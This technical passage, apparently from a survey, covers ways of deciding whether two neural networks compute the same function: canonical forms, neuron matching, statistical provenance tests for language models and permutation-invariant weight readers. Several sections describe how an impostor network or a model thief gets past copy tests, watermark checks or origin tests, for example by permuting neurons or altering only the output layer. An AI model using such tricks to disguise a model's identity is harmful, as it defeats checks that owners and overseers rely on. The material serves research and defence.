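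A small change to a list of single numbers changes the sorted list only slightly. For example, (0.500, 0.501) and (0.502, 0.501) give nearly the same list when sorted, because numbers are almost equal when they trade places. Sorting neurons by their biases can change the result much more, because each neuron's other weights move with it, and two neurons with almost equal biases can have very different weights.

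Changing the sorting rule doesn't help, as an example with two neurons shows. The neurons have equal output weights, and each is a point in a plane with its input weight on one axis and its bias on the other. If both points rotate half a turn around their midpoint, they swap positions without ever meeting.

Suppose a continuous rule puts neuron 1 first at the start of the rotation. The two neurons are never equal, so the rule cannot switch to neuron 2 without a jump, and neuron 1 is still first at the end. But neuron 1 now has the weights that neuron 2 started with. The final network is a reordering of the original, so its standard form should be the same, yet the first neuron has different weights. Any rule that gives both networks the same standard form must therefore jump somewhere during the rotation. The same rotation is possible in any hidden layer of a deeper network.

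The rotation leaves general position because the biases of the two rotating neurons become equal at some point. Dayan and colleagues can have a continuous rule despite the impossibility theorem because excluding ties cuts the space of weights into separate regions, one for each order of the biases, and any path between regions has to cross a tie.

Dym and colleagues propose avoiding the jumps by giving up the single standard form. Their method sorts the items along several directions, each of which combines an item's numbers into one score. A function such as a neural network computes an output for each resulting order, and the method averages the outputs. Each order's weight in the average is proportional to the smallest gap between scores in that direction, so the weight falls to zero as a tie is about to change the order. For 32 distinct neurons with three numbers each, fewer than 100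 directions are enough to make the average continuous, whereas an equally weighted average would need all 32! orders.

One test of the idea used handwritten digits, each represented by 100 points in random order. A classifier given the points in that order reached 25.5% accuracy. Sorting the points from left to right raised this to 85.6%, and two versions that used weighted averages reached 88.4% and 88.7%. Removing the jumps therefore added about 3 percentage points, compared with about 60 from removing the arbitrary order. However, these are average results on ordinary data, and an agent loses the whole benefit of cooperation if its partner happens to have a near-tie.

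Converting to standard form can do much more harm when the raw weights were already well aligned. In *Weight-Space Physics* (Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues, 2026), each trained network draws samples from a physical model with particular settings, and a second model learns to generate the network's weights from those settings. Göbel and colleagues compared four such generators on raw weights and on weights in standard form, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well the generated networks sample.

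| Generator | Raw weights | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Göbel and colleagues' own | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Converting the networks to standard form helped only the first generator, and the best score on raw weights was higher than the best score in standard form. A plausible cause is that a small difference in weights can change the sorting order and make the standard form jump. The networks came from two families, and the weights within each family had a common origin, so neighbouring networks probably had similar raw weights that sorting could make dissimilar.

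### What a match and a mismatch prove

If two networks have exactly the same standard form, they compute the same function, because no step of the conversion changes what a network computes. This holds even if the agent broke ties arbitrarily or overlooked a dead neuron. Exact matching therefore has a false acceptance rate of 0, but matching within a tolerance does not guarantee this.

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, a mismatch between standard forms is as conclusive as a match. The two networks must compute different functions, because Farrugia-Roberts's theorem covers every weight vector, including those with redundant neurons.

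For ReLU networks, a mismatch can mean only that the two networks lie in different orbits. The two networks for the tent function have these standard forms, rounded to two decimals:

(0.71, −0.71, 1.41), (1, 0, −2), (0.71, 0.71, 1.41)

(−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), (−1, 0, −2), (−0.71, 0.71, 1.41).

Only the signs of the input weights differ. With one hidden layer, the agent can always handle this difference by comparing the totals and straight parts from Theiss and colleagues' criterion instead. Both tent networks have totals of 1.41, −2 and 1.41, and a straight part of zero.

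In deeper ReLU networks, a mismatch proves that the functions differ if at least one of the networks is known to be identifiable, the two have the same architecture, and the agent has resolved all ties. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) seeks conditions on the weights that guarantee this property. Without such a guarantee, a hidden symmetry of the kind described in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* may be responsible. Even a dead neuron can cause a mismatch if the sign check misses it. The second-layer neuron

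relu(relu(x) − relu(x + 1))

has a positive incoming weight, so the first step keeps it. Yet relu(x) is never larger than relu(x + 1), so the neuron always outputs zero.

A longer list of rules could catch this case and many others, but no fast procedure can catch them all unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function can be done in polynomial time if they have one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upward. A standard form that was quick to compute and identical for all equivalent networks would solve the problem in polynomial time at every depth, which would imply P = NP.

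## Matching the neurons of two networks and measuring what differs

Sorting works well for exactly equivalent networks, but if two networks are only nearly equivalent, a little noise can change the order of their neurons. An agent can avoid this problem by matching instead, which means pairing each neuron of one network with a similar neuron of the other and then measuring the difference that remains.

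### One hidden layer

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the agent first removes redundant neurons and scales the rest, as it would to compute a standard form. It then computes the squared distance between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other, using the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weights. It chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance, and the square root of that total is the remainder.

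The table gives the squared distances from A's neurons to those of B, which computes the same function, and to those of A′, which does not.

| | B: (−1, 0, 5) | B: (0.6, 0.8, 10) | A′: (0.6, 0.8, 25) | A′: (−1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: (0.6, 0.8, 10)** | 28.2 | 0 | 225 | 67.2 |
| **A: (−1, 0, 5)** | 0 | 28.2 | 403.2 | 9 |

Between A and B, the best pairing leaves a remainder of zero. Between A and A′, the sums of squared differences for the two possible pairings are 225 + 9 = 234 and 67.2 + 403.2 = 470.4. The agent picks the pairing with the smaller sum, which leaves a remainder of √234, or about 15.3. Matching also correctly pairs the neurons in the earlier near-tie, which sorting paired incorrectly.

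Finding the pairing with the smallest total difference is called the assignment problem. A layer of n neurons has n! possible pairings, but Harold Kuhn's Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, finds the best one in time that grows as n³. For 32 neurons, n³ is about 33,000.

Matching can still overstate the difference between nearly equivalent networks. Suppose an opponent splits A's first neuron into two copies with outgoing weights 2.5 and 7.5, and noise then makes their incoming weights slightly different. The agent can no longer merge the copies exactly. It pairs the larger copy with A's neuron and leaves the smaller one unpaired, so the remainder is about 3.5 even though the outputs have barely changed.

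### What a small remainder guarantees

With one input, a scaled neuron's output is at most √(x² + 1). Suppose the outgoing weights of two paired neurons differ by e, their incoming vectors differ by a length d, and one of the outgoing weights is a. Their contributions to the output then differ by at most

(e + |a|d)·√(x² + 1).

If the two networks have the same output bias, the difference between their outputs is at most the sum of this quantity over all pairs. For A and A′ at x = 0, the sum is 15 + 3 = 18 and the actual difference is 12.

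Limiting the difference between two networks' outputs does not always guarantee that they lead to the same action. In the earlier example, each program cooperates when its network's output is above 9. At x = −1.81, A's output is 9.05, so A cooperates. An impostor whose network copies A's but lowers the second outgoing weight from 5 to 4.97 has an output just under 9 and defects, although its remainder is only 0.03. Any tolerance above 0.03 therefore lets this impostor exploit A at inputs where A's output is near the threshold. The damage depends on how often such inputs occur.

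### Several hidden layers

In a network with one hidden layer, the mismatch between two neurons doesn't depend on how the agent pairs the others, because the inputs and outputs have a fixed order. With two hidden layers, each weight between them connects two hidden neurons. The agent can compare two such weights only after pairing the neurons at both ends, so the pairings in the two layers depend on each other.

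In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) proved that finding the best overall pairing is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best.

Their practical method fixes the pairing in every hidden layer except one, which leaves an ordinary assignment problem. It solves that problem, moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing improves. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes, but the method can stop too early. Take the network

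2·relu(relu(0.8x + 0.6y)) + relu(relu(0.6x + 0.8y))

and a copy with the two neurons swapped in both hidden layers. The method measures agreement by multiplying corresponding weights and adding the products. A higher agreement means a smaller distance.

| Layers swapped back | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 7.92 |
| First only | 6.00 |
| Second only | 6.92 |
| Both | 9.00 |

Swapping either layer alone makes the agreement worse, so the method stops at 7.92. This leaves a distance of about 1.5 between the two networks even though they are exact copies, so a copy test that relied on this distance would wrongly reject them.

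A copy test can do better by working forward from the inputs. It pairs the first-layer neurons by their incoming weights and biases alone, reorders the second layer's incoming weights to match, and then repeats the process for each later layer. In this example, it finds both swaps. Because merging has already removed duplicate neurons, the forward method always succeeds on exact copies. It also succeeds on near copies if the noise is small compared with the differences between neurons. The hardness result therefore matters mostly for networks that are not near copies, such as two networks trained separately.

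Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights, reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other, and mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions. The mixtures performed much worse than the original networks when the neurons had not been reordered. Reordering eliminated this loss in performance for classifiers of handwritten digits and for wide networks trained on small colour photographs. It reduced the loss by 67% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Narrow networks did not mix well even after reordering.

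Two networks can compute different functions even if averaging their matched weights produces a network that performs well. In some cases the averaged network had a lower loss than either original, which would have been impossible if the matched weights were equal, because the average would then have been the same network. If the averaged network performs badly, a good pairing may still exist that the search missed.

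### Matching by activations

An alternative to matching by weights, also described in the overview *Model Merging* (2026), is to run both networks on the same inputs and pair the neurons that respond most similarly. A neuron's output does not depend on the order of the neurons in earlier layers, so each layer is a separate assignment problem. This removes the difficulty with the doubly swapped network. On the input (1, 0), the neurons in both of that network's hidden layers output 0.8 and 0.6, which is enough to pair them correctly.

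Matching neurons by their activations requires suitable inputs. Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching by weights gave results of similar quality, was orders of magnitude faster, and needed no data.

In *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) designed 160 inputs to restore the neuron order of a stolen image classifier so that the owner's watermark could be read again. Each input pushed every neuron in a layer toward one of two output levels. The 160 responses gave each neuron a code with enough redundancy to tolerate some errors.

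With the designed inputs, they put 98.4% of the neurons back in place. With ordinary training images and the same two-level code, they managed 1.0%, about what guessing would achieve in a layer of 128 neurons. Permuting the neurons had reduced the success rate of ownership checks to 0% for all four watermarking schemes they tried. In one set of tests, alignment raised that rate to between 95% and 99%. When the thief had also fine-tuned the network (trained it further), inputs designed for that case restored between 75% and 90%.

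Kutomanov compares neurons using only their activation regions, the sets of inputs on which they are active. The method scales the neurons and runs both networks on a sample of inputs. The distance between two neurons is the number of inputs that activate exactly one of them, divided by the number that activate at least one. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the neurons, and the average distance between paired neurons is the distance between the layers. A small change in a neuron's weights moves its region only slightly, so near-ties don't cause jumps in the distance.

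The number of sample points needed grows quickly with layer size. Kutomanov compared two networks with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, each trained to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. A bound from learning theory required at least 15,823 points, and Kutomanov used 16,000. For much larger layers, the estimate is in the millions. Both networks classified about 99% of points correctly, although their neurons divided the plane along visibly different lines.

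This measure has a serious gap as a copy test because it ignores the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer. A's neurons are active for x > −4/3 and for x < 0. With inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, the distance between these two regions is 2/3. B's neurons have the same two regions, so its distance from A is correctly zero. But A′ differs from A only in its outgoing weights, so it has the same regions too, and its distance from A is also zero. A test based on this measure alone would wrongly accept A′ as a copy of A.

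Agreement on a sample is also weak evidence of agreement on other inputs, as with the input-nullspace changes described earlier. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that such cases are common, because the data reaching a layer often lie close to a flat subspace.

They mainly study a way to make matching unnecessary. The designer fixes part of each weight matrix in advance, differently for each neuron, and training changes only the rest. Reordering the trainable weights then usually changes the function. Two players who agreed on such an architecture could compare their weights position by position. Bürgin and colleagues show that fixing weights does not always make matching unnecessary in practice. When the data are nearly flat, neurons can often compensate for their different fixed weights, and separate training runs may still assign the same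 role to different neurons.

### A statistical test for shared origin

Matching can also help to establish whether one model derives from another. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to reject, is that the two models' weight vectors are statistically independent. They treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with independent starting weights count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs.

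The basic version is a permutation test:

1. Measure how similar the two weight vectors are, position by position.
2. Make many copies of the first model, each with its neurons in a random order, and measure how similar each copy is to the second model.
3. Find where the original ranks among the copies.

If the models are independent, neuron 17 of one is unrelated to neuron 17 of the other, so the original order is equally likely to take any rank among the random orders. If the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first, its neuron 17 still resembles the original neuron 17, so the original order should rank first. With 99 reordered copies, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first when the models are independent, so a first-place rank gives a p-value of 0.01.

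These p-values are exact if every order of the neurons is equally likely in the starting weights and training treats all neurons alike. Common training methods meet the second condition. The proof holds however the second model was made, as long as it is independent of the first.

Since 99 copies cannot give a p-value below 0.01, Zhu and colleagues also use a quicker version based on matching. They pair the neurons by cosine similarity and check whether each neuron's partner has a similar position. A standard formula turns the correlation between positions into a p-value, and another combines the results from all layers.

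They tried the tests on 21 language models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, a model from Meta. These form 210 pairs, and the tests identified all 69 that are related by fine-tuning. The table compares four of the models with Llama 2 7B. The last column gives the logarithm of the difference between the two models' outputs, so a lower number means more similar behaviour.

| Model | Related to Llama 2? | p-value, permutation test | p-value, matching weights | Output difference (log) |
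|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, first version | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | −10.24 |

The test still found the connection between Llemma and Llama 2, even though Llemma's developers had trained it on 750 billion more words and word fragments. Yet the two unrelated models produce outputs closer to Llama 2's than its two descendants do, so comparing outputs would have picked out the wrong models as related.

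### A test that withstands reordering

The exact test depends on neurons keeping their positions. If someone fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its neurons, neuron 17 may end up in position 902. The original order then matches no better than a random one, and the p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test still rarely flags unrelated models as related, but it can no longer detect related ones. When Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 with rotations and rescalings that left its outputs unchanged, the two quick versions of the test gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, so neither detected the functionally identical copy.

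An opponent could also exploit the exact test in the other direction by reordering an unrelated model's neurons to resemble the target's as closely as possible. The matched positions would then agree, and the p-value would be tiny. The proof doesn't protect against this, because the opponent used the target to arrange the unrelated model's neurons.

The robust version relies on the gated layers found in many language models. Each hidden neuron in these layers has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and the network multiplies the two results. Reordering the neurons must move both sets together, or the function changes. Zhu and colleagues therefore match the neurons twice, once by their gate responses and once by their up responses, and check whether the two pairings agree.

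If a thief moves neurons 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2, both pairings are 3, 1, 2. They agree with each other even though neither matches the original order. For unrelated models, the two pairings should agree only by chance.

The resulting number is not proven to be an exact p-value, because nobody has a complete list of the changes that preserve a language model's outputs. But it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs, where its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. It was practically zero for all 69 related pairs and for the disguised copies. It also stayed extremely small when Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of the 32 gated layers in a fine-tuned model with a new layer trained from scratch to imitate it.

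As a control, they trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order. At four points during training, the robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last is below the usual 5% significance level, but one such value among four is not very surprising.

Matching can be too flexible to identify related models. Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo a rotation directly by searching for the one that best aligned two weight matrices. The search found good alignments even for independent models, so its results could not be used to distinguish them from related ones.

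### Newer tests of origin

The 2025 tests cannot determine whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using a third model from the same family to infer which of two related models came first.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026), another successor, avoids matching by comparing products of weight matrices in which any reordering of the neurons cancels out. Permuting the neurons of fine-tuned models changed the resulting similarity score by less than 10⁻⁷, while the cosine similarity of the raw weights lost more than 93% of its signal. On GPT-2, the calculation took 5 milliseconds, compared with 388 milliseconds for a method that searches for an alignment.

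Other tests need only a suspect model's outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) obtains exact p-values from the order of the original model's training data. The developer has to disclose at least part of that order for outsiders to check the result. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a suspect with several possible sources, but its guarantee excludes the case a copy test must recognize, where two models produce identical outputs.

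*Stemma* (2026), which also works from outputs, assumes that the suspect's provider may know the general method but not the test questions. In open-source game theory, however, the opponent can read the whole test, including any questions stored in it.

### Shared origin and same function

All these tests check for common ancestry, which is usually the wrong criterion for a copy test. The matching-based tests of Zhu and colleagues check whether the pairing of neurons is too orderly to be a coincidence. They do not measure how much the paired neurons still differ, which determines whether the two networks act alike.

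An impostor can exploit this easily. Reversing the signs of A's output weights gives −2·relu(3x + 4) − 5·relu(−x), which is never positive. A program that cooperates only when its network's output is above 9 would always defect with this network. The altered network's hidden neurons are identical to A's, so any test of origin that uses only the hidden layers would find the two related. The same trick works on a language model, since changing only its final output layer doesn't affect the robust test's result. The false acceptance rate α for such an impostor is 1, so the condition 3α + 2β ≤ 2 fails for every β.

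Testing for shared ancestry also wrongly rejects some functionally identical networks. It rejects a separately trained network that happens to compute the same function, and a perfect imitation trained from new starting weights, because neither shares an origin with the network it matches. *Stemma* defines models as unrelated if neither derives from the other or from a common source, however similar their training or performance.

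| Opponent | Same function? | Shared origin? | Error if the agent tests for origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered copy | Yes | Yes | None |
| Fine-tuned copy that now defects | No | Yes | False acceptance |
| Separately trained equivalent | Yes | No | False refusal |
| Unrelated network | No | No | None |

Ancestry is the right criterion when the rules call for it, as in a dispute over a stolen model. It can also stand in for function, as it does for Nakayama's kin programs, if the rules let players change a common starting network only by steps that preserve its function. Fine-tuning does not preserve function, so an agent that relies on ancestry has to verify every step between the common ancestor and its opponent.

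## Building a reader whose output ignores neuron order and scale

When two neurons nearly tie, a small change in the weights can change their sorted order, and matching has to search for a good pairing. An agent can avoid both problems by computing a summary of the opponent's weights that doesn't depend on the order or scale of the neurons. A model that takes another network's weights as input is a reader, and a reader is invariant if a symmetry of those weights leaves its output unchanged. The agent can run an invariant reader on the opponent's weights and on its own, then compare the outputs.

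### One hidden layer

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one input and one output. Describe a neuron with input weight w, bias b and output weight a by three entries:

(|a|w, |a|b, sign of a).

Rescaling multiplies w and b by a positive number and divides a by the same number, so the description does not change. The description is also enough to compute the neuron's contribution, because a·relu(wx + b) equals the sign of a times relu(|a|wx + |a|b).

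| Network | Descriptions of its neurons |
|---|---|
| A | (6, 8, +) and (−5, 0, +) |
| B | (−5, 0, +) and (6, 8, +) |
| A′ | (15, 20, +) and (−2, 0, +) |

The reader applies one function φ to each description, adds up the results, and applies a second function to the total. The order of the descriptions does not affect the sum, so it does not affect the output. This design is called DeepSets.

The choice of φ matters. If φ leaves the descriptions as they are, with + written as 1, then A and B both have the total (1, 8, 2) and A′ has (13, 20, 2). But relu(3x + 4) + relu(−2x + 4) also has the total (1, 8, 2), and it computes a different function from A. A better φ works out the neuron's contribution at a few fixed inputs, such as −2, 0 and 1. The totals are then the network's own outputs:

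| Network | Total of the descriptions | Total of the contributions at −2, 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 8, 2) | (10, 8, 14) |
| A′ | (13, 20, 2) | (4, 20, 35) |
| relu(3x + 4) + relu(−2x + 4) | (1, 8, 2) | (8, 8, 9) |

In practice, φ is a small neural network that learns what to compute. If φ has enough outputs, the total determines every description. For n neurons, φ can do this by outputting all products of up to n entries of a description, with repeats allowed.

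Each neuron's description must contain both its incoming and outgoing weights. Summing the two kinds of weights separately across neurons would fail to distinguish A from A′, just as sorting them in separate lists did. Scaling the neurons first would distinguish A from A′, but not from another functionally different network, made by swapping A's scaled output weights, 10 and 5.

With several outputs, a is a list of weights. Its length then replaces |a|, and its direction replaces the sign.

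### Linear layers for deeper networks

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's outgoing weights lead to other hidden neurons, which have no fixed order either. A single description per neuron no longer works, so the reader gathers information in stages. Each stage computes new numbers for every weight and bias. The stages are equivariant, which means that reordering the neurons reorders these numbers in the same way. Only the last step pools the numbers into an output that doesn't depend on neuron order.

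Two groups published the basic equivariant layer in 2023. Navon and colleagues called their readers DWSNets, for deep weight-space networks, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, called theirs neural functionals. For the weight that connects neuron k to neuron j in the next layer, Zhou and colleagues' layer computes a weighted combination of

- the weight itself;
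- the sum of all weights into j and the sum of all weights out of k, both from the same matrix;
- the sum of the weights into k, from the previous matrix, and of the weights out of j, from the next one;
- the grand total of every weight matrix in the network.

The coefficients depend on the layer, not on the individual neuron. Zhou and colleagues prove that every linear equivariant layer has this form if neurons can be reordered within each layer, including the input and output layers. Ignoring biases, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 1,120 weights. An unrestricted linear layer from weights to weights would need about 1.25 million coefficients, while a layer of this form needs 22.

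A reader stacks several such layers with a nonlinear function between them, then sums the entries of each matrix and each list of biases. Without the nonlinear function, the reader would give the same output for A and A′. The raw input weights, biases and output weights sum to (2, 4, 7) for both networks. One equivariant layer can add each neuron's output weight to its input weight, which gives 5 and 4 for A, and 8 and 1 for A′. Both pairs still sum to 9. But if the reader subtracts 4 from each number and applies ReLU before summing, the result is 1 for A and 4 for A′.

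The swapped version of A also gets 1, as it should. B gets 8.5, which is further from the output for A than the output for A′ is, even though A and B compute the same function. This happens because the reader's layers ignore only the order of the neurons.

A reader can also ignore differences that change what a network computes. The layer with 22 coefficients treats a network's inputs as interchangeable, so it would give the same output for a network and for a version with inputs x and y swapped. Zhou and colleagues fix this by attaching a position label to each input and output. Their other version, which is mathematically equivalent to the DWSNets layer, treats only hidden neurons as interchangeable, but its number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs.

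*Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) describes the same danger for readers built on attention. Ordinary attention among all the weights would ignore every rearrangement of them, including the exchange that turns A into A′. The paper instead lets the rows of one weight matrix attend to the columns of the adjacent one, which line up only if both belong to the same neurons. With a label added for each layer, the resulting reader ignores reorderings of neurons within a layer but no other rearrangements of the weights.

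Recurrent networks need different layers because reordering the neurons reorders both the rows and the columns of the recurrent matrix. *Universal Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Finn and Harrison, 2024) gives an algorithm that constructs the equivariant layer for any architecture from a list of which dimensions are reordered together. For an ordinary weight matrix, the layer has four basic operations, which keep each entry or replace it with its row sum, column sum or the grand total. A recurrent matrix has 15, because the layer can also treat a neuron's connection to itself separately and compare the connection from j to k with the one from k to j. This case matters for a copy test because strategies for repeated games often run on recurrent networks, as Crayton's do. Kozyra and Bronstein's program for deriving symmetries from code does not accept recurrent networks.

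### Passing messages along the network's connections

A different family of readers treats the opponent as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines between them. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, write out a simple version:

1. Each neuron starts with a list of features computed from its bias, and each connection starts with features computed from its weight.
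2. Along each connection, the reader computes a message from the connection's features and those of the neuron at the other end. Every neuron adds up its incoming messages.
3. A small network combines each neuron's old features with this sum, and another updates the connections.
4. After several rounds, the reader pools the features of all neurons.

Messages can travel in the direction of the computation or in both directions. Forward messages can reproduce the opponent's calculation if each message is the weight times the sending neuron's value, and each neuron's update adds the bias to the sum of its incoming messages and applies ReLU. For example, when network A receives the input x = 1, its hidden neurons have the values 7 and 0, and its output neuron has the value 2 × 7 + 5 × 0 = 14.

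The reader applies the same few functions to every neuron and connection, so it has the same number of weights however wide the opponent is. This avoids the problem described in the background section, that a simple network could not read an opponent with as many weights as itself. One version of Kozyra and Bronstein's reader has 73,000 weights and processes transformers with up to 9.1 million.

### Making the reader ignore scale

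Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, changed the message-passing steps so that rescaling a neuron rescales its features by the same factor. Their design is called ScaleGMN. Suppose someone multiplies the incoming weights and bias of neuron i by qᵢ, and those of neuron j by qⱼ, and compensates in the outgoing weights. The weight from j to i then changes by the factor qᵢ/qⱼ. ScaleGMN multiplies the features of j by those of the connection, so the message changes by

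qⱼ × qᵢ/qⱼ = qᵢ,

which is the right factor for neuron i.

An ordinary network would lose this factor when it updates the features. ScaleGMN multiplies a linear function of the feature list x, which keeps the factor, by a nonlinear function of x/‖x‖, which does not depend on the factor. For example, multiplying x by x/‖x‖ entry by entry and adding the results gives the length ‖x‖.

With this choice, A's neurons have lengths 5 and 1, computed from (3, 4) and (−1, 0). The output neuron multiplies these lengths by the output weights and adds the results, which gives 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15. B also gives 10 × 0.5 + 1 × 10 = 15, but A′ gives 5 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 27.

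For tanh and sine networks, where the only rescaling that preserves the network's function is a sign flip, the reader can apply a small network to both x and −x and add the results. Flipping the sign of x swaps the two terms, which doesn't change the sum.

Tran and Tran-Huu (2024), in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, extended the linear layers instead. *Equivariant Polynomial Functional Networks* (2024) defines a monomial matrix as one with exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. Such a matrix is a permutation matrix multiplied by a diagonal matrix, so it reorders and rescales in one step. The one that turns A into B has rows (0, 0.5) and (2, 0), and it sends A's input weights (3, −1) to (−0.5, 6). Tran and Tran-Huu's layers handle permutations together with positive scaling for ReLU, or with sign flips for tanh and sine. They also prove that, for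 fully connected and convolutional networks, any group of weight changes that preserves the function of every network consists of monomial matrices. A reader built from these layers therefore has no other symmetry of the whole weight space to account for, although particular weight vectors can still have hidden symmetries.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues argue that these linear layers are not expressive enough. The layers also require a fixed architecture, while message passing works on networks of any width.

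### Copied neurons and small noise

Splitting a neuron changes a network's width, which affects the output of every reader above. Ma and colleagues built a reader whose output stays the same when every neuron in a layer has the same number of copies. It multiplies each weight by the number of neurons in the layer the weight comes from, and uses averages where the earlier design used sums. For example, duplicating both neurons of A and halving their output weights of 2 and 5 gives output weights of 1, 1, 2.5 and 2.5. Multiplied by the new width of 4, these become 4, 4, 10 and 10. A's original output weights multiplied by its width of 2 are 4 and 10, so the averages are equal.

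If someone splits only one of A's neurons, the reader's outputs for A and the split network differ, because the two copies make up two thirds of the average, whereas the original neuron made up half. A copy test based on this reader could fail to recognize the split network as a copy of A.

Ma and colleagues also found that the reader can give very different outputs for two networks with nearly the same function if their weights differ by random noise. For example, a layer might have 1,000 neurons, each with output 1 and each connected by a weight of 0.001 to every neuron in the next layer. If noise randomly raises or lowers each weight by 0.001, the changes mostly cancel when a neuron adds up its 1,000 inputs, so its total moves from 1 by only about 0.03. But the reader first multiplies the weights by 1,000, so each becomes 0 or 2 instead of 1. If it then squares them, their average is 2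 instead of 1.

Their fix is to have the weights only multiply neuron features, as in the opponent's calculation. The noise then cancels in the reader too. The forward version of this design is also unaffected by uneven splits among the copies, such as output weights of 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 1. If its final answer used only the features of the output neurons, splitting a single neuron would not affect it either.

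Ma and colleagues trained readers on narrow networks and tested them on wider ones. The repaired design did best in every comparison. Its scores stayed almost flat up to 42 times the training width when the wide networks were trained with starting weights and learning rates adjusted to their width. The scores fell when those networks were trained with standard settings. A reader can apply what it has learned to networks of another width only if independently trained networks of different widths resemble each other.

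### Benchmark results

Researchers usually test readers on tens of thousands of small networks, each trained to reproduce one picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the brightness there. The reader takes only the network's weights as input and classifies the picture, either as one of ten handwritten digits or as one of ten kinds of clothing. Another common task is to rank image classifiers by their accuracy on new images. This is scored with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

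The table combines results from Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Kozyra and Bronstein. The ordinary network and the summary statistics are baselines.

| Reader | Year | Digits | Clothing | Ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on raw weights | baseline | 17.6% | 19.9% | – |
| Summary statistics of the weights | baseline | – | – | 0.915 |
| DWSNets | 2023 | 85.7% | 67.1% | – |
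| Neural functionals, hidden layers only | 2023 | 79.1% | 68.9% | 0.934 |
| Message passing (Kofinas and colleagues) | 2024 | 94.7% | 74.2% | 0.931 |
| ScaleGMN, messages in both directions | 2024 | 96.6% | 80.8% | 0.941 |
| Universal Weight Encoder (Kozyra and Bronstein) | 2026 | 98.2% | 85.3% | 0.933 |

Accounting for the arbitrary order of neurons greatly improves accuracy. The ordinary network barely beats the 10% expected from guessing. The Universal Weight Encoder, which combines local equivariant updates with attention among summaries of whole layers, has the highest accuracy on both image tasks.

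These scores are weaker evidence about copy tests than they look. The picture networks use the sine function, so flipping the signs of a neuron's weights does not change what the network computes. The Universal Weight Encoder does not account for these flips, yet it scores higher than ScaleGMN, which does, so a high score does not show that a reader treats equivalent networks alike. In the ranking task, plain summary statistics come within 0.03 of the best reader, although similar statistics could not distinguish grim from tit-for-tat in Crayton's experiments. None of the tasks includes an opponent who searches for weights that the reader misjudges.

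Kozyra and Bronstein also made a harder test from 1,200 image-recognition transformers with 100 architectures. The reader had to rank 12 networks of the same architecture, which it had not seen in training, by how well they performed. The Universal Weight Encoder reached a τ of 0.80, against 0.55 for the best earlier reader. On architectures larger than any in training, the scores were 0.75 and 0.58. Each reader was trained only once, so part of these differences could be chance.

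Equivariant readers can also write weights. In a standard test, the reader changes the weights of a network that encodes an image of a digit so that the strokes become thicker. Dayan and colleagues cut the lowest previous error by 34% by having the reader write eight networks and averaging their outputs. They explain the improvement by suggesting that the edited image can be too complex for a single network of the original size.

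### What invariant readers can represent

Dayan and colleagues asked what readers that ignore neuron order could compute if they were as large as necessary. They first proved that DWSNets, both kinds of neural functionals and the common message-passing readers are equally powerful, because each can imitate the layers of the others. Their main result for copy tests concerns quantities that depend only on the realized function. Write f_v for the function that the weight vector v realizes, let Ψ be any continuous quantity that depends only on this function over a bounded range of inputs, and let K be a closed and bounded set of weight vectors of one architecture. Then for every ε > 0 there is an invariant reader Φ with

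|Ψ(f_v) − Φ(v)| < ε for every v in K.

The proof has three steps:

1. Navon and colleagues had shown that a reader can reproduce the opponent's output at any chosen input. If two networks differ at some input, the reader for that input therefore separates them.
2. It follows that two networks compute the same function if every reader gives them equal outputs.
3. A general theorem about equivariant networks says that readers can approximate any continuous quantity that never distinguishes two inputs which all readers confuse. Such inputs compute the same function by step 2, so Ψ never distinguishes them.

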